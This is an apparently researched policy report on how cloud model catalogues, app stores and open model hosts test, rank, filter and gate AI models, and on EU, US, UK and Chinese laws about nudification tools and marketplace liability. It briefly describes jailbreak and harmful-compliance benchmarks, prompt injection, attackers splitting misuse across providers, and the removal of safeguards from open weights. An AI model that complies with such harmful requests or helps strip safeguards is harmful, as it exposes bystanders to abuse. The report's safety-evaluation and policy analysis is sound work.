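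Bedrock customers once had to switch on each model they wanted. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that the models AWS runs as a service would be available by default. Anthropic's models still require a form, which asks for a description of the intended use and a website, though an individual can link to a personal project instead. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so the form is more useful as a record for later investigations than as a check.

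Customers must follow both AWS's terms and the developer's licence, which they accept when they first use the model. The developer may also be the formal seller. AI21 Labs, for example, sells its own models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. This could help AWS argue that it is only an intermediary, as Amazon has argued about goods on its shopping site.

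### Models Microsoft has tested and models it only lists

Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in its catalogue into two groups. It sells one group directly, under its own terms, after an internal review. The other group comes from partners and the wider community, who typically validate the models themselves. Microsoft says this second group makes up the vast majority of the catalogue, and it acknowledges in its guide to safety evaluations that it has not evaluated any of these models.

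A model's group depends on who sells it and indicates little about its safety. Anthropic's Claude models are in the untested group. xAI's Grok is in the tested group, although Microsoft found several versions of it less safe than the other models it had tested. Microsoft's evaluation of a model therefore does not mean that Microsoft endorses it as safe.

Microsoft also scans its most visible models for malware, software flaws, backdoors and signs of tampering, and marks the scanned ones in the catalogue. It warns that no scan can detect everything and advises customers to rely above all on their own trust in the developer. Microsoft has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the company manages AI and does not involve testing individual models.

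### What Microsoft's safety rankings measure

In June 2025, Microsoft began ranking models by safety as well as by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, its head of responsible AI, said customers would be able to "directly shop and understand" the models, according to Verdict. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes a chart that plots quality against safety, so that customers can find the highest-quality model that meets their chosen safety level.

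The rankings use three public tests, whose details come from Microsoft.

| Test | What it measures | Better score | Microsoft's content filters during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often the model fulfils harmful requests | Lower | Off |
| ToxiGen | How well the model recognises hateful statements about 13 minority groups | Higher | Off |
| WMDP | What the model knows about dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security | Lower | On, but they don't target these topics |

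The main safety ranking relies on HarmBench, which includes requests for help with hacking, harassment and chemical weapons. Software judges each reply, and the score is simple:

attack success rate = harmful replies ÷ requests

Microsoft sends each request to the models in plain words, whereas the original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a university database of AI tests. Microsoft's pages for two Grok models say the safety chart shows "jailbreak success rates", meaning how often people can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. If Microsoft followed its published method, the chart instead shows how often a model complies when someone just asks. A bad score on this measure is arguably more worrying, because people need no skill to exploit the weakness.

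The Stanford database lists HarmBench as having 400 requests and marks it as saturated, meaning that many models do too well for the test to separate them. A model that fulfils 8 of the 400 requests scores 2% and one that fulfils 12 scores 3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ranking is therefore more useful for identifying bad models than for ordering good ones. The overall score also mixes quite different harms. One of the three groups of requests concerns copyright, so a model that reproduces song lyrics could rank below one that helps a hacker.

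ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hate speech, which is different from whether it will write any. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged statements that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful statements that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If half of the statements were hateful, a model that flagged every one would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and would score 0.67, so a middling score is little evidence that a model can tell hateful statements from others.

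WMDP is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. It tests knowledge and doesn't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a very capable model that refuses all of them can look more dangerous than a weak model that refuses none.

The rankings give priority to models Microsoft sells directly. They cover only text models, so a customer can't use them to find out whether an image generator will undress someone in a photo. Microsoft acknowledges that no single test captures a model's safety and that the scores may overestimate or underestimate real risks.

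### Grok on Foundry and Bedrock

Bad test results can delay a listing. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, around the time its chatbot on X was praising Hitler. Microsoft spent July red teaming the model (deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses), and a source told The Verge that some early reports were "very ugly". Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it planned to give Grok 4 to only a handful of customers at first, according to The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025).

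Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers that September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* described a month of work with xAI, including a suite of safety tests. The model's catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), still warned that Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content than the other models Microsoft had tested. The bad results had delayed xAI by about two months.

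Microsoft has since repeated the warning for three newer versions. In February 2026 it added Grok 4.1 Fast with a built-in safety instruction that customers cannot turn off, according to Moneypenny's *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (2026). On its pages *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, Microsoft calls those models "less safe" than others and requires customers to add both a safety instruction and its content filter. It acknowledges that these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

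Four warnings in a row suggest that publishing bad results didn't make xAI catch up with its competitors. Grok may still have improved, since Microsoft compares it with other models, which were probably improving too.

Amazon added Grok 4.3 on 15 June 2026. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommends it for work such as customer support and legal research, and mentions no safety tests. AWS's *Grok 4.6*, the page for a version added in August, lists prices, regions and features but no safety results. AWS may well have tested both models without publishing the results. A customer who compared Amazon's catalogue with Microsoft's would find warnings about Grok only in Microsoft's, and might wrongly conclude that Amazon's version was safer. Publishing the warnings could therefore put Microsoft at a disadvantage.

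The Grok models on these pages produce only text, so neither cloud company was selling the image feature that people had used to digitally undress women on X.

### DeepSeek-R1 on Foundry and Bedrock

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model R1 in January 2025. Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue the same month. It said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", which can't have taken more than a couple of weeks.

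The model's current page is much less reassuring. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Microsoft says that it and outside researchers found R1 more likely than other models to produce harmful content. It adds that the reasoning R1 writes before an answer may be more harmful than the answer, so customers may want to hide that reasoning. Microsoft recommends its content filter for R1 but requires it for the newer Grok models. It later listed an updated R1 that it said scored about as badly as the original.

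Microsoft also retrained R1 to reduce harmful answers and remove some restrictions that reflected the Chinese government's views, according to Microsoft's *MAI DS R1*. It could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights. A cloud company can therefore sometimes fix problems in an open model it lists, though Microsoft also continued to sell the original.

Amazon's customers could run R1 from 30 January 2025, and AWS began offering it as a fully managed service in March. AWS "strongly" recommended that customers add its filters and test the model with its evaluation tools. Both companies left much of the safety work to customers, who know how they plan to use the model but may have little experience testing one.

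### Whether buyers respond to the rankings

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* reported, while Microsoft was preparing the rankings, that the catalogue's leaderboard was expected to influence which models customers chose. Nobody appears to have published evidence that the safety scores have affected those choices. Microsoft could check by comparing sales of low-ranked models before and after June 2025.

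The limited evidence suggests that many businesses will use a model with weak safeguards. Thousands of customers had deployed R1 on Bedrock by late March 2025, according to unwire.hk (2025). Those customers had not seen Microsoft's rankings, which came later, and many may have used R1 for work such as coding, where offensive answers hardly matter. Moneypenny reported that use of Grok 4 on Foundry had kept growing despite the warning on its page, but gave no figures.

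Reputation may matter more than test scores. *AWS reportedly to tuck Grok into Bedrock, despite zero enterprise demand* (Quinn, 2026) quotes a security manager at a bank who associates Grok with revenge porn and says "our bank wants nothing to do with it". The bank apparently avoided the supplier because another of the supplier's products had harmed bystanders. Deepfakes didn't put the bank itself at risk, and the versions of Grok in these catalogues couldn't make them. This is one anecdote from a column that was hostile to Grok, but it shows how harm to bystanders can affect business sales without any law or ranking.

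### Monitoring during use

Foundry applies content filters to text models by default, checking both requests and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft lets customers adjust the filters for each deployment and, for some models, turn them off. Customers who run a Hugging Face model on machines they rent through Foundry have to add their own filtering.

AWS has focused more on spotting customers who break the rules. Its software classifies model inputs and outputs and looks for repeated violations. In the spring of 2026, AWS told customers that no person read their conversations during this process, that Bedrock did not store them, and that developers might receive only statistics. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described exceptions for particular models, and, according to ConductAtlas, the service terms allowed storage for up to 30 days to detect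 violations.

Google sells customers protection against attacks on their own systems. For example, Google Cloud advertises Model Armor to businesses that use Claude. Model Armor guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

### Claude Mythos Preview: access limits set by the supplier

Anthropic, a supplier, set the strictest limits in these catalogues. In April 2026, it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It instead offered the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Participants could use it through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

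The cloud companies enforced the limit on who could use Mythos Preview. On Bedrock, only organisations on an initial list had access, and AWS's account managers contacted them. Customers couldn't apply through a form, although they could for other Claude models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes the cautious release as a joint approach by Anthropic and AWS that gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. It doesn't explain who drew up the list or how anyone checked the organisations on it.

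In Google's even briefer announcement, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) writes that a "select group" of Google's customers could use the model, but describes no customer checks or safety tests by Google. The cloud companies may have advised Anthropic about customers they knew well, but their announcements show only that they controlled access and give no sign that they vetted anyone independently.

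In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that passes risky requests about subjects such as computer security and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those limits, went only to a small group of vetted customers. For both models on Bedrock, Anthropic required that it keep for 30 days everything customers sent and received, and that its staff be able to review the material. Customers had to agree before using Fable 5, and AWS warned them that their data would leave AWS's security boundary.

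Anthropic wanted the records because some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation, as when an attacker splits a job into many small requests that each look harmless. An attacker might also divide the work among several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own part. A developer that receives records from those companies could notice the combined activity.

This condition reduced the confidentiality that attracts businesses to Bedrock. A cloud company would be reluctant to impose it alone because customers could move to a competitor. Anthropic could insist on it because nobody else had the model. As long as the model's weights stay secret, Anthropic can set the same rule at every distributor, so an attacker gains nothing by looking for the most careless one.

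### Which risks customers pay to reduce

Much of what Microsoft does fits Hua and Spier's case in which buyers bear the harm and can observe the auditing. Microsoft scans models for malware, which could expose a customer's data, and filters insulting chatbot output, which could embarrass the company using the chatbot.

Microsoft's default filters do much less about risks mainly to people other than its customers. They don't target dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry or computer security, so Microsoft can leave them on when it tests models for that knowledge. Microsoft may catch misuse of this knowledge in other ways, and criminals may prefer services less likely to identify them. But a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help with a cyberattack.

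Refusing to list R1 would achieve little, because anyone can download it. The full model has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, but people can rent suitable machines elsewhere or run one of the smaller versions on a laptop. Listing R1 may make its use somewhat safer, because customers get Microsoft's filters unless they turn them off. But Microsoft advertises the models it sells directly, including R1, as "secure and managed by Microsoft", which may reassure customers more than R1's test results justify.

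Cloud companies have more influence over closed models such as Grok, whose developers want to reach large businesses. Microsoft used that influence in the summer of 2025, when it withheld Grok 4 from most customers while working with xAI on safety. Microsoft would find this harder to do now, because xAI could send impatient customers to Amazon, which also sells Grok through Bedrock.

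## Laws that make marketplaces answerable for what they list

Bystanders can't take their business elsewhere, so a marketplace may need a legal reason to protect them. Under most of the laws discussed here, a marketplace has no duty to act until someone reports a particular listing, but China requires app stores to check AI apps before listing them. Legislators mostly had websites and phone apps in mind, so it is often unclear how the rules apply to a site that distributes model files.

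### The European Union's hosting rules

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to nearly all online hosts in the EU since February 2024. A host isn't liable for illegal material that a user uploads unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. Every host must offer a way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful reader could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the material is illegal.

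EU countries can't require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host that voluntarily searches what it stores keeps its protection from liability, so under European law, inspecting listings adds little liability risk for a marketplace.

These rules cover open model hosts and app stores because both store what other people upload. Cloud catalogues are a harder case, because when Amazon or Microsoft chooses a model, signs a contract with its developer and adds the model itself, it can't easily claim to be storing a user's upload.

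Sites where consumers buy from traders must also collect and check traders' identity details, which makes it easier for victims to sue the traders. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce wider risks, including gender-based violence. Apple's App Store and Google Play are in this group. Hugging Face probably isn't, since it has about 18 million users worldwide, though the threshold also counts visitors without accounts. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

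The DSA mostly leaves other laws to define what is illegal. For example, a 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise distributing programs designed primarily for hacking, if the distributor intends them for that use. A model that its uploader advertises for cyberattacks might therefore be illegal content, while a general coding model would not be. The EU had no common ban on nudify apps themselves until December 2026.

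### Is a model host a distributor under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act applies to distributors of AI systems as well as to the companies that develop and use them, as the law firm Cooley explains. A distributor is a company, other than the developer or importer, that makes an AI system available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. An app store seems to fit this definition.

Distributors' specific duties concern only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The distributor must check that the system has the required safety marking, a declaration of conformity and instructions. These checks are mostly of paperwork, and the distributor doesn't have to test the system. It must withhold the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus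 on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

A site that hosts model files can argue that it isn't a distributor. The Act's definition of a distributor covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. On this reading, a page offering only weights falls outside the definition, while a Hugging Face demo that visitors can use in a browser may fall inside it.

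The European Commission's guidelines on labelling AI content define platforms' responsibilities narrowly. According to the law firm Covington, the guidelines do not treat a platform that only passes on AI content made by others as a deployer, the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. But the guidelines concern pictures and text, so they leave the responsibilities of sites that distribute models largely unsettled.

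### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban nudification. The Council, which represents national governments, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final law came into force on 27 July, but companies had until 2 December to comply.

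*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban. The Act bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A developer breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and if the system lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the abuse and allow the developer to correct problems that people report. A person or company using a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

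The apps that hid deepfake tools behind pet-photo editors clearly fall under the intended-purpose test. Many ordinary face-swap apps, including most of those that Daffalla and colleagues tested, may fail the second test. The developers of image-editing demos that undress someone after one plain request may fail it too. The ban probably doesn't cover bikini pictures, because they don't show intimate parts, so it covers fewer apps than the Tech Transparency Project counted.

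The ban doesn't name marketplaces. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, which the developer normally does. The omission seems deliberate, because Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the ban, says he wanted to ban the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Even so, the ban increases marketplaces' duties under the DSA. A listing for a banned system is now arguably illegal content, so a store or host that receives a clear report has to act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta about nudification apps on their services and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.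 These requests do not mean the companies have broken the law, but they could lead to fines, according to Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026).

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

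### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

American marketplaces have much stronger protection than European ones. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike a European host, an American one generally keeps this protection even after someone tells it about the material. Courts have often applied Section 230 to app stores, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). A site that hosts models uploaded by strangers would presumably claim the same protection.

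Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, and it protects a company only from claims about information that others provide. A marketplace that runs a model on its own computers helps create any picture the model generates, so its protection is less certain than that of a site offering the model as a download. This could matter for cloud catalogues and Hugging Face's demos.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires some platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It covers sexual deepfakes as well as real photographs. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements and can seek more than $50,000 per violation.

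The Act covers sites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. Civitai, where users post the pictures they make, seems to be one, and Hugging Face may be another. But the duty applies to images, not the tools that make them. If someone posted a sexual picture of a woman to advertise an adapter made to depict her, she could make Civitai take down the picture but not the adapter. The Act also does little about app stores, where users don't post the pictures they create.

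### California's law on helping deepfake pornography services

California has gone further. Its law on sexual deepfakes originally applied only to people who made or shared the pictures. A 2025 amendment, AB 621, also lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the prohibited conduct. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

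The text in LegiScan's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) defines a deepfake pornography service as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. A victim or public prosecutor can send evidence to a company that helps keep such a service running. If the company doesn't take all necessary steps within 30 days to stop helping, a court will presume that it knowingly or recklessly aided the abuse. A court can extend this period if the police need more time to investigate.

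Victims can claim between $1,500 and $50,000 without proving the size of their loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without having to show that anyone was harmed. A notice telling users not to undress people without consent is not a defence.

This procedure works best against a single-purpose nudify site. It is harder to use against a face-swap app, whose developer can say that its primary purpose is harmless. A prosecutor could still try to prove directly that a store knowingly helped. But the law prohibits creating *and* intentionally disclosing a deepfake, so the prosecutor might have to show that users shared their pictures.

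AB 621 also exempts conduct that Section 230 protects. A company that supplies payment processing or computing power to a nudify site therefore seems more exposed to liability than one that lists it. An adapter is a file, so it probably isn't a "service", though a demo running on Hugging Face's machines might be.

### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored AB 621. In August 2024, his office had already sued the operators of some of the most-visited deepfake pornography sites. By June 2025, it had shut down ten sites, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Chiu told legislators that existing law let companies profit with impunity from helping these sites, according to the California Senate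 Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025).

On 16 July 2026, Chiu sent letters to Apple about eight apps and to Google about five. According to TechSpot, most of the developers advertised their apps as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that the apps could put people's faces onto explicit images or generate fake nudes. Chiu gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers.

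The letters accused Apple and Google of aiding the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing their payments and taking a share. The payments argument was an attempt to get around Section 230. A store that lists an app is arguably distributing someone else's information, but handling the customer's money is the store's own conduct. In a 2022 case about casino-style games, a federal judge in California accepted similar reasoning, holding that Section 230 protected Apple, Google and Meta for hosting the games but not for processing players' payments. That was an early ruling in a gambling case, so it gives Chiu's argument only modest support.

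Chiu also had to show that the companies knew about the problem or were reckless. He wrote in his letters that they had been on notice for nearly a year, according to The Indian Express' *AI 'nudify' apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US*. He was probably referring to August 2025, when 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to technology and payment companies about sexual deepfakes. That general warning is weaker evidence than the list of particular apps in the July letters.

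Of the 13 apps, Google suspended all five in its store. Apple removed three of the eight in its store and began closing their developers' accounts. It also told four other developers to fix violations or risk removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Apple's statement doesn't account for the eighth app. The suspensions and removals left at most five of the 13 apps available. Malwarebytes counted ten because it overlooked Google's suspensions.

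The city does not appear to have sued either company by early December. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) was still urging attorneys general to act against the stores. She works for UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group that had organised a similar appeal from 55 groups in May. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November over sexualised images made with Grok, but that case targets the company behind the model, not the stores that distribute it.

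Apple's explicit ban on nudify apps followed in October, and in November three Democratic senators asked Apple, Google and Meta why their enforcement had failed. Apple replied that some developers add forbidden features after approval, and Senator Ron Wyden's office said Apple should therefore keep reviewing apps after listing them, according to UA.News' *US senators rebuke Apple and Google over weak child protection*.

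The letters got at least eight apps removed without a trial. They didn't establish whether a store is liable, and the companies mostly dealt with the apps Chiu had named. If courts accept his argument, any city attorney in California could use it. It still wouldn't cover free apps, apps that collect payment on their own websites, or most models on Hugging Face.

### China's checks before listing

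China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a category that includes AI-generated faces, voices and images, require app stores to review apps before listing them. The store must check whether a deep-synthesis app has completed any required safety assessment and registration with the authorities. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

Since September 2025, rules on labelling AI content have also required stores to ask each developer whether its app generates AI content. If it does, the store must examine the developer's material on how the app labels that content. Neither set of rules specifies its own fine for a store that fails to check, and regulators rely instead on penalties in other laws.

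These checks are easier than searching for every harmful use, because a reviewer can see whether a registration number exists. But a developer can complete the paperwork and still supply a model that makes fake nude images of people. In June 2025, China's internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and other products in a campaign whose targets included undressing tools. Stores therefore hadn't kept all these products out, though the labelling rules weren't yet in force and many of the products may never have gone through an app store.

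The rules apply to platforms that distribute applications, so they fit an Android app store well but do not clearly cover a site for downloading model weights. A cloud company that offers an AI service to the public has its own duties, but a model catalogue for programmers is not clearly an app store either.

### The United Kingdom's ban on nudification tools

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok, it said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime for companies to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent.

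The word "designed" would make the offence narrower than the EU's ban, which can also cover a general image editor with poor safeguards. It's unclear whether an app store "supplies" an app that another company developed. The bill also has a separate offence for tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. As the government introduced it in February 2025, that offence carried up to five years in prison, but it protected hosts that didn't know about a tool or removed it promptly after finding out. Similar protection in the nudification offence would make that offence work much like the DSA for marketplaces.

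Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites where users share content to deal with illegal material, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. This duty could cover pictures and perhaps other uploads on sites that host models. App stores as such have no equivalent duties, though ministers can extend the Act to them after a report by the regulator, Ofcom.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

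The EU's ban places most of the duties on the developer of the finished system, while California's law also applies to companies that serve it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show that regulating the wrong company can make a product less safe. PNAS published the study in July 2026.

In the model, a general-purpose developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's AI model for hospitals, then improves it and sells the result. The two share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

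If only the specialist has to meet the minimum, the developer can spend less on safety and still collect its share of the revenue, because it knows the specialist will make up any shortfall.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the companies split equally, and adding x points costs a company x²/40. Without regulation, each company adds 10 points at a cost of 2.5, so the product has 20 points and each company earns a profit of 7.5.

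Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 16 safety points. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 16. The developer then receives 8 at no cost, more than the 7.5 it earned before, so it adds nothing. The rule was meant to raise safety but lowers it from 20 points to 16.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
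|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 for the finished product | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 12 for the developer's model and 24 for the finished product | 12 | 12 | 24 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

In the last row, the product is safer and both companies earn more. Each benefits from the other's work on safety, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do more.

In this example, a minimum for the specialist backfires only if it is between 15 and 20. Below 15, the developer still prefers to add 10 points. Above 20, the finished product must be safer than it would have been without regulation, unless the minimum is so high that one of the companies gives up. Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire across a broad class of such models, but not when it applies only to the developer.

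The danger applies most clearly to cloud catalogues, because a cloud company can make a model safer by adding filters, as Microsoft does with Grok. If the law required a modest level of safety from the cloud company alone, a developer could leave more of the safety work to that company.

App stores and open hosts mostly accept or refuse what others have made. A developer that neglects safety therefore risks rejection and can't count on the marketplace to fix the product, so a rule that the marketplace enforces by refusing products should make the developer do more safety work.

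The effect also depends on some safeguards already existing. Customers in Laufer and colleagues' model pay for safety, but users of nudify apps don't. Few image and video demos on Hugging Face have an output filter, so even a weak rule for hosts could hardly reduce their safeguards. The model's result is therefore a poor argument against rules on deepfake tools, though it is a good reason not to regulate cloud companies alone.

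The EU's ban could have a similar problem when an app uses another company's image model. The app's developer has to prevent abuse, so the model's supplier might leave the filtering to the developer. A large supplier such as xAI has less reason to do this because the ban also covers its own app.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that the second company builds on the first company's safety work, but they note that further training can weaken that work, especially when the weights are public. A strict duty on the original developer may therefore achieve little if a host also lists versions with the safeguards removed.

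### Objections to liability

TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the core of AB 621 even after legislators clarified it. The group objected to letting a victim or prosecutor sue any company that keeps serving a deepfake pornography site for 30 days after a notice, because the company would have to judge the accusation before a court did.

A marketplace that can be penalized for what it lists has good reason to remove doubtful products. If a store takes 15% of a $10 purchase, it earns $1.50, so a single $25,000 penalty would wipe out its commission on about 16,700 purchases. The store might reasonably respond to a weak complaint by banning a harmless face-swap app rather than paying lawyers to defend it, and the developer would lose a business.

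AB 621 limits this risk by applying the 30-day presumption only to services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes, and only after the company receives sufficient evidence. The DSA requires hosts to explain their removals and, except for small companies, offer an appeal. The Take It Down Act protects less against mistaken removals. Platforms have only 48 hours to act, they aren't liable for removing lawful material in good faith, and the Act gives the poster no formal way to contest the removal.

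So far, the larger problem with deepfake tools seems to be that marketplaces have removed too few of them. Hugging Face left some adapters up after reporters sent it links, and Apple gave four of the developers in Chiu's letters a chance to fix their apps. Stronger liability could make removing too much the larger problem, so it would be useful for marketplaces to publish how many removals they later reverse.

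Supporters of AB 621 also point out that victims can rarely do anything before the pictures exist. Lawyers writing in the Daily Journal argue that AB 621 rightly applies to intermediaries that "turn a blind eye" to abuse. This argument strongly supports liability after a specific notice, but gives less support for requiring a host to search every file.

Small hosts may struggle to afford lawyers and round-the-clock moderators. The DSA exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover from its extra duties for platforms, though they still have to handle reports. The AI Act limits fines for small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two maximums. Such a company with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €2.8 million for breaking the nudification ban, while a company too large for this concession, with a turnover of €100 million, could pay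 up to €35 million.

Such exemptions help honest hobby sites but create a gap, because users can move to the least careful host. The law has even less effect on hosts that ignore it. According to Entrevue, enforcement is particularly challenging against platforms outside the EU. The law professor Philipp Hacker, however, expects large companies to think harder about safeguards.

The danger to open research is greatest for general image models. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules but not from the nudification ban. The ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" abuse, but anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filter. If regulators interpret the requirement strictly, developers might stop publishing capable image models in Europe, and hosts might remove older ones that researchers use to study deepfake detection. If regulators accept removable filters,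 the ban will do little about downloadable tools.

A reasonable middle course is possible. The Act doesn't cover systems developed solely for scientific research, and regulators could accept other precautions, such as removing sexual images from a model's training data. A host could also limit risky image models to approved researchers. None of this would require the host to restrict ordinary language models, which the ban on intimate images barely affects.

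These laws fit narrow abusive products much better than general models, as one would expect from Kraakman's conditions. Few of them would make a host pay for the damage if someone used a downloaded language model to plan a cyberattack.

### Which marketplaces each law covers

Several entries in this table are interpretations that courts have yet to test.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Penalty | Open model host | App store | Cloud catalogue |
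|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Knowledge of illegal content, often from a report; very large platforms must also assess risks | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Covered | Covered; Apple and Google have the extra duties | Unclear for models the company adds itself |
| EU: AI Act duties on distributors | Supplying a high-risk AI system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Probably not for bare weights; possibly for demos | Covered for high-risk apps | Possibly, if it supplies complete systems |
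| EU: nudification ban | Placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it for abuse | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Not directly for others' uploads, but must act on clear reports under the DSA | Same as an open host | Possibly, if it supplies the system as its own |
| US: Section 230 | None; it protects services from liability | None | Probably protected for others' uploads | Often protected for hosting; disputed for payments | Less certain when it runs the model |
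| US: Take It Down Act | A valid request to remove an intimate image | More than $50,000 per violation | Possibly for posted pictures, but not for models | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| California: AB 621 | Knowingly or recklessly helping; presumed 30 days after sufficient evidence about a deepfake pornography service | $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, plus damages to victims | Possibly for demos, unless Section 230 protects it | Possibly, especially for payments | Possibly, if it supplies computing to such a service |
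| China: deep synthesis and labelling rules | A developer submits an app for listing | Set by other laws | Unclear | Covered | Probably not as an app store |
| UK: nudification offence, as announced in January 2026 | Supplying a tool designed to make intimate images without consent | Criminal penalties | Unclear for others' uploads | Unclear for others' apps | Unlikely for general models |

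## Testing models at scale and sharing the results

Most of these laws apply only after a marketplace learns about a particular listing, so someone has to find the harmful listings. Journalists, researchers and prosecutors have done much of that work. Marketplaces could do more of it themselves with automatic tests, and researchers published several such tests in 2026.

### Testing hosted image tools

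Bouchaud and Faddoul describe a prototype that automatically tests for the fault AI Forensics had found by hand in its audit of Hugging Face's demos. The prototype gives an image-editing demo a picture of a person. One program then checks whether the returned picture is sexual, and another compares the faces in the two pictures to check whether they show the same person.

The face comparison is necessary because many sexual images harm nobody. A nudity detector alone would flag both an art tool that draws nudes of imaginary people and a demo that undresses whoever is in the photo. Such a demo works with or without the person's consent, so the host can decide that it needs a filter without determining whether anyone consented.

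Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that each demo runs its author's own code, but 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing demos use the same free software for their web pages, which lets other programs send requests automatically. An employee could test the remaining nine or so by hand in an afternoon.

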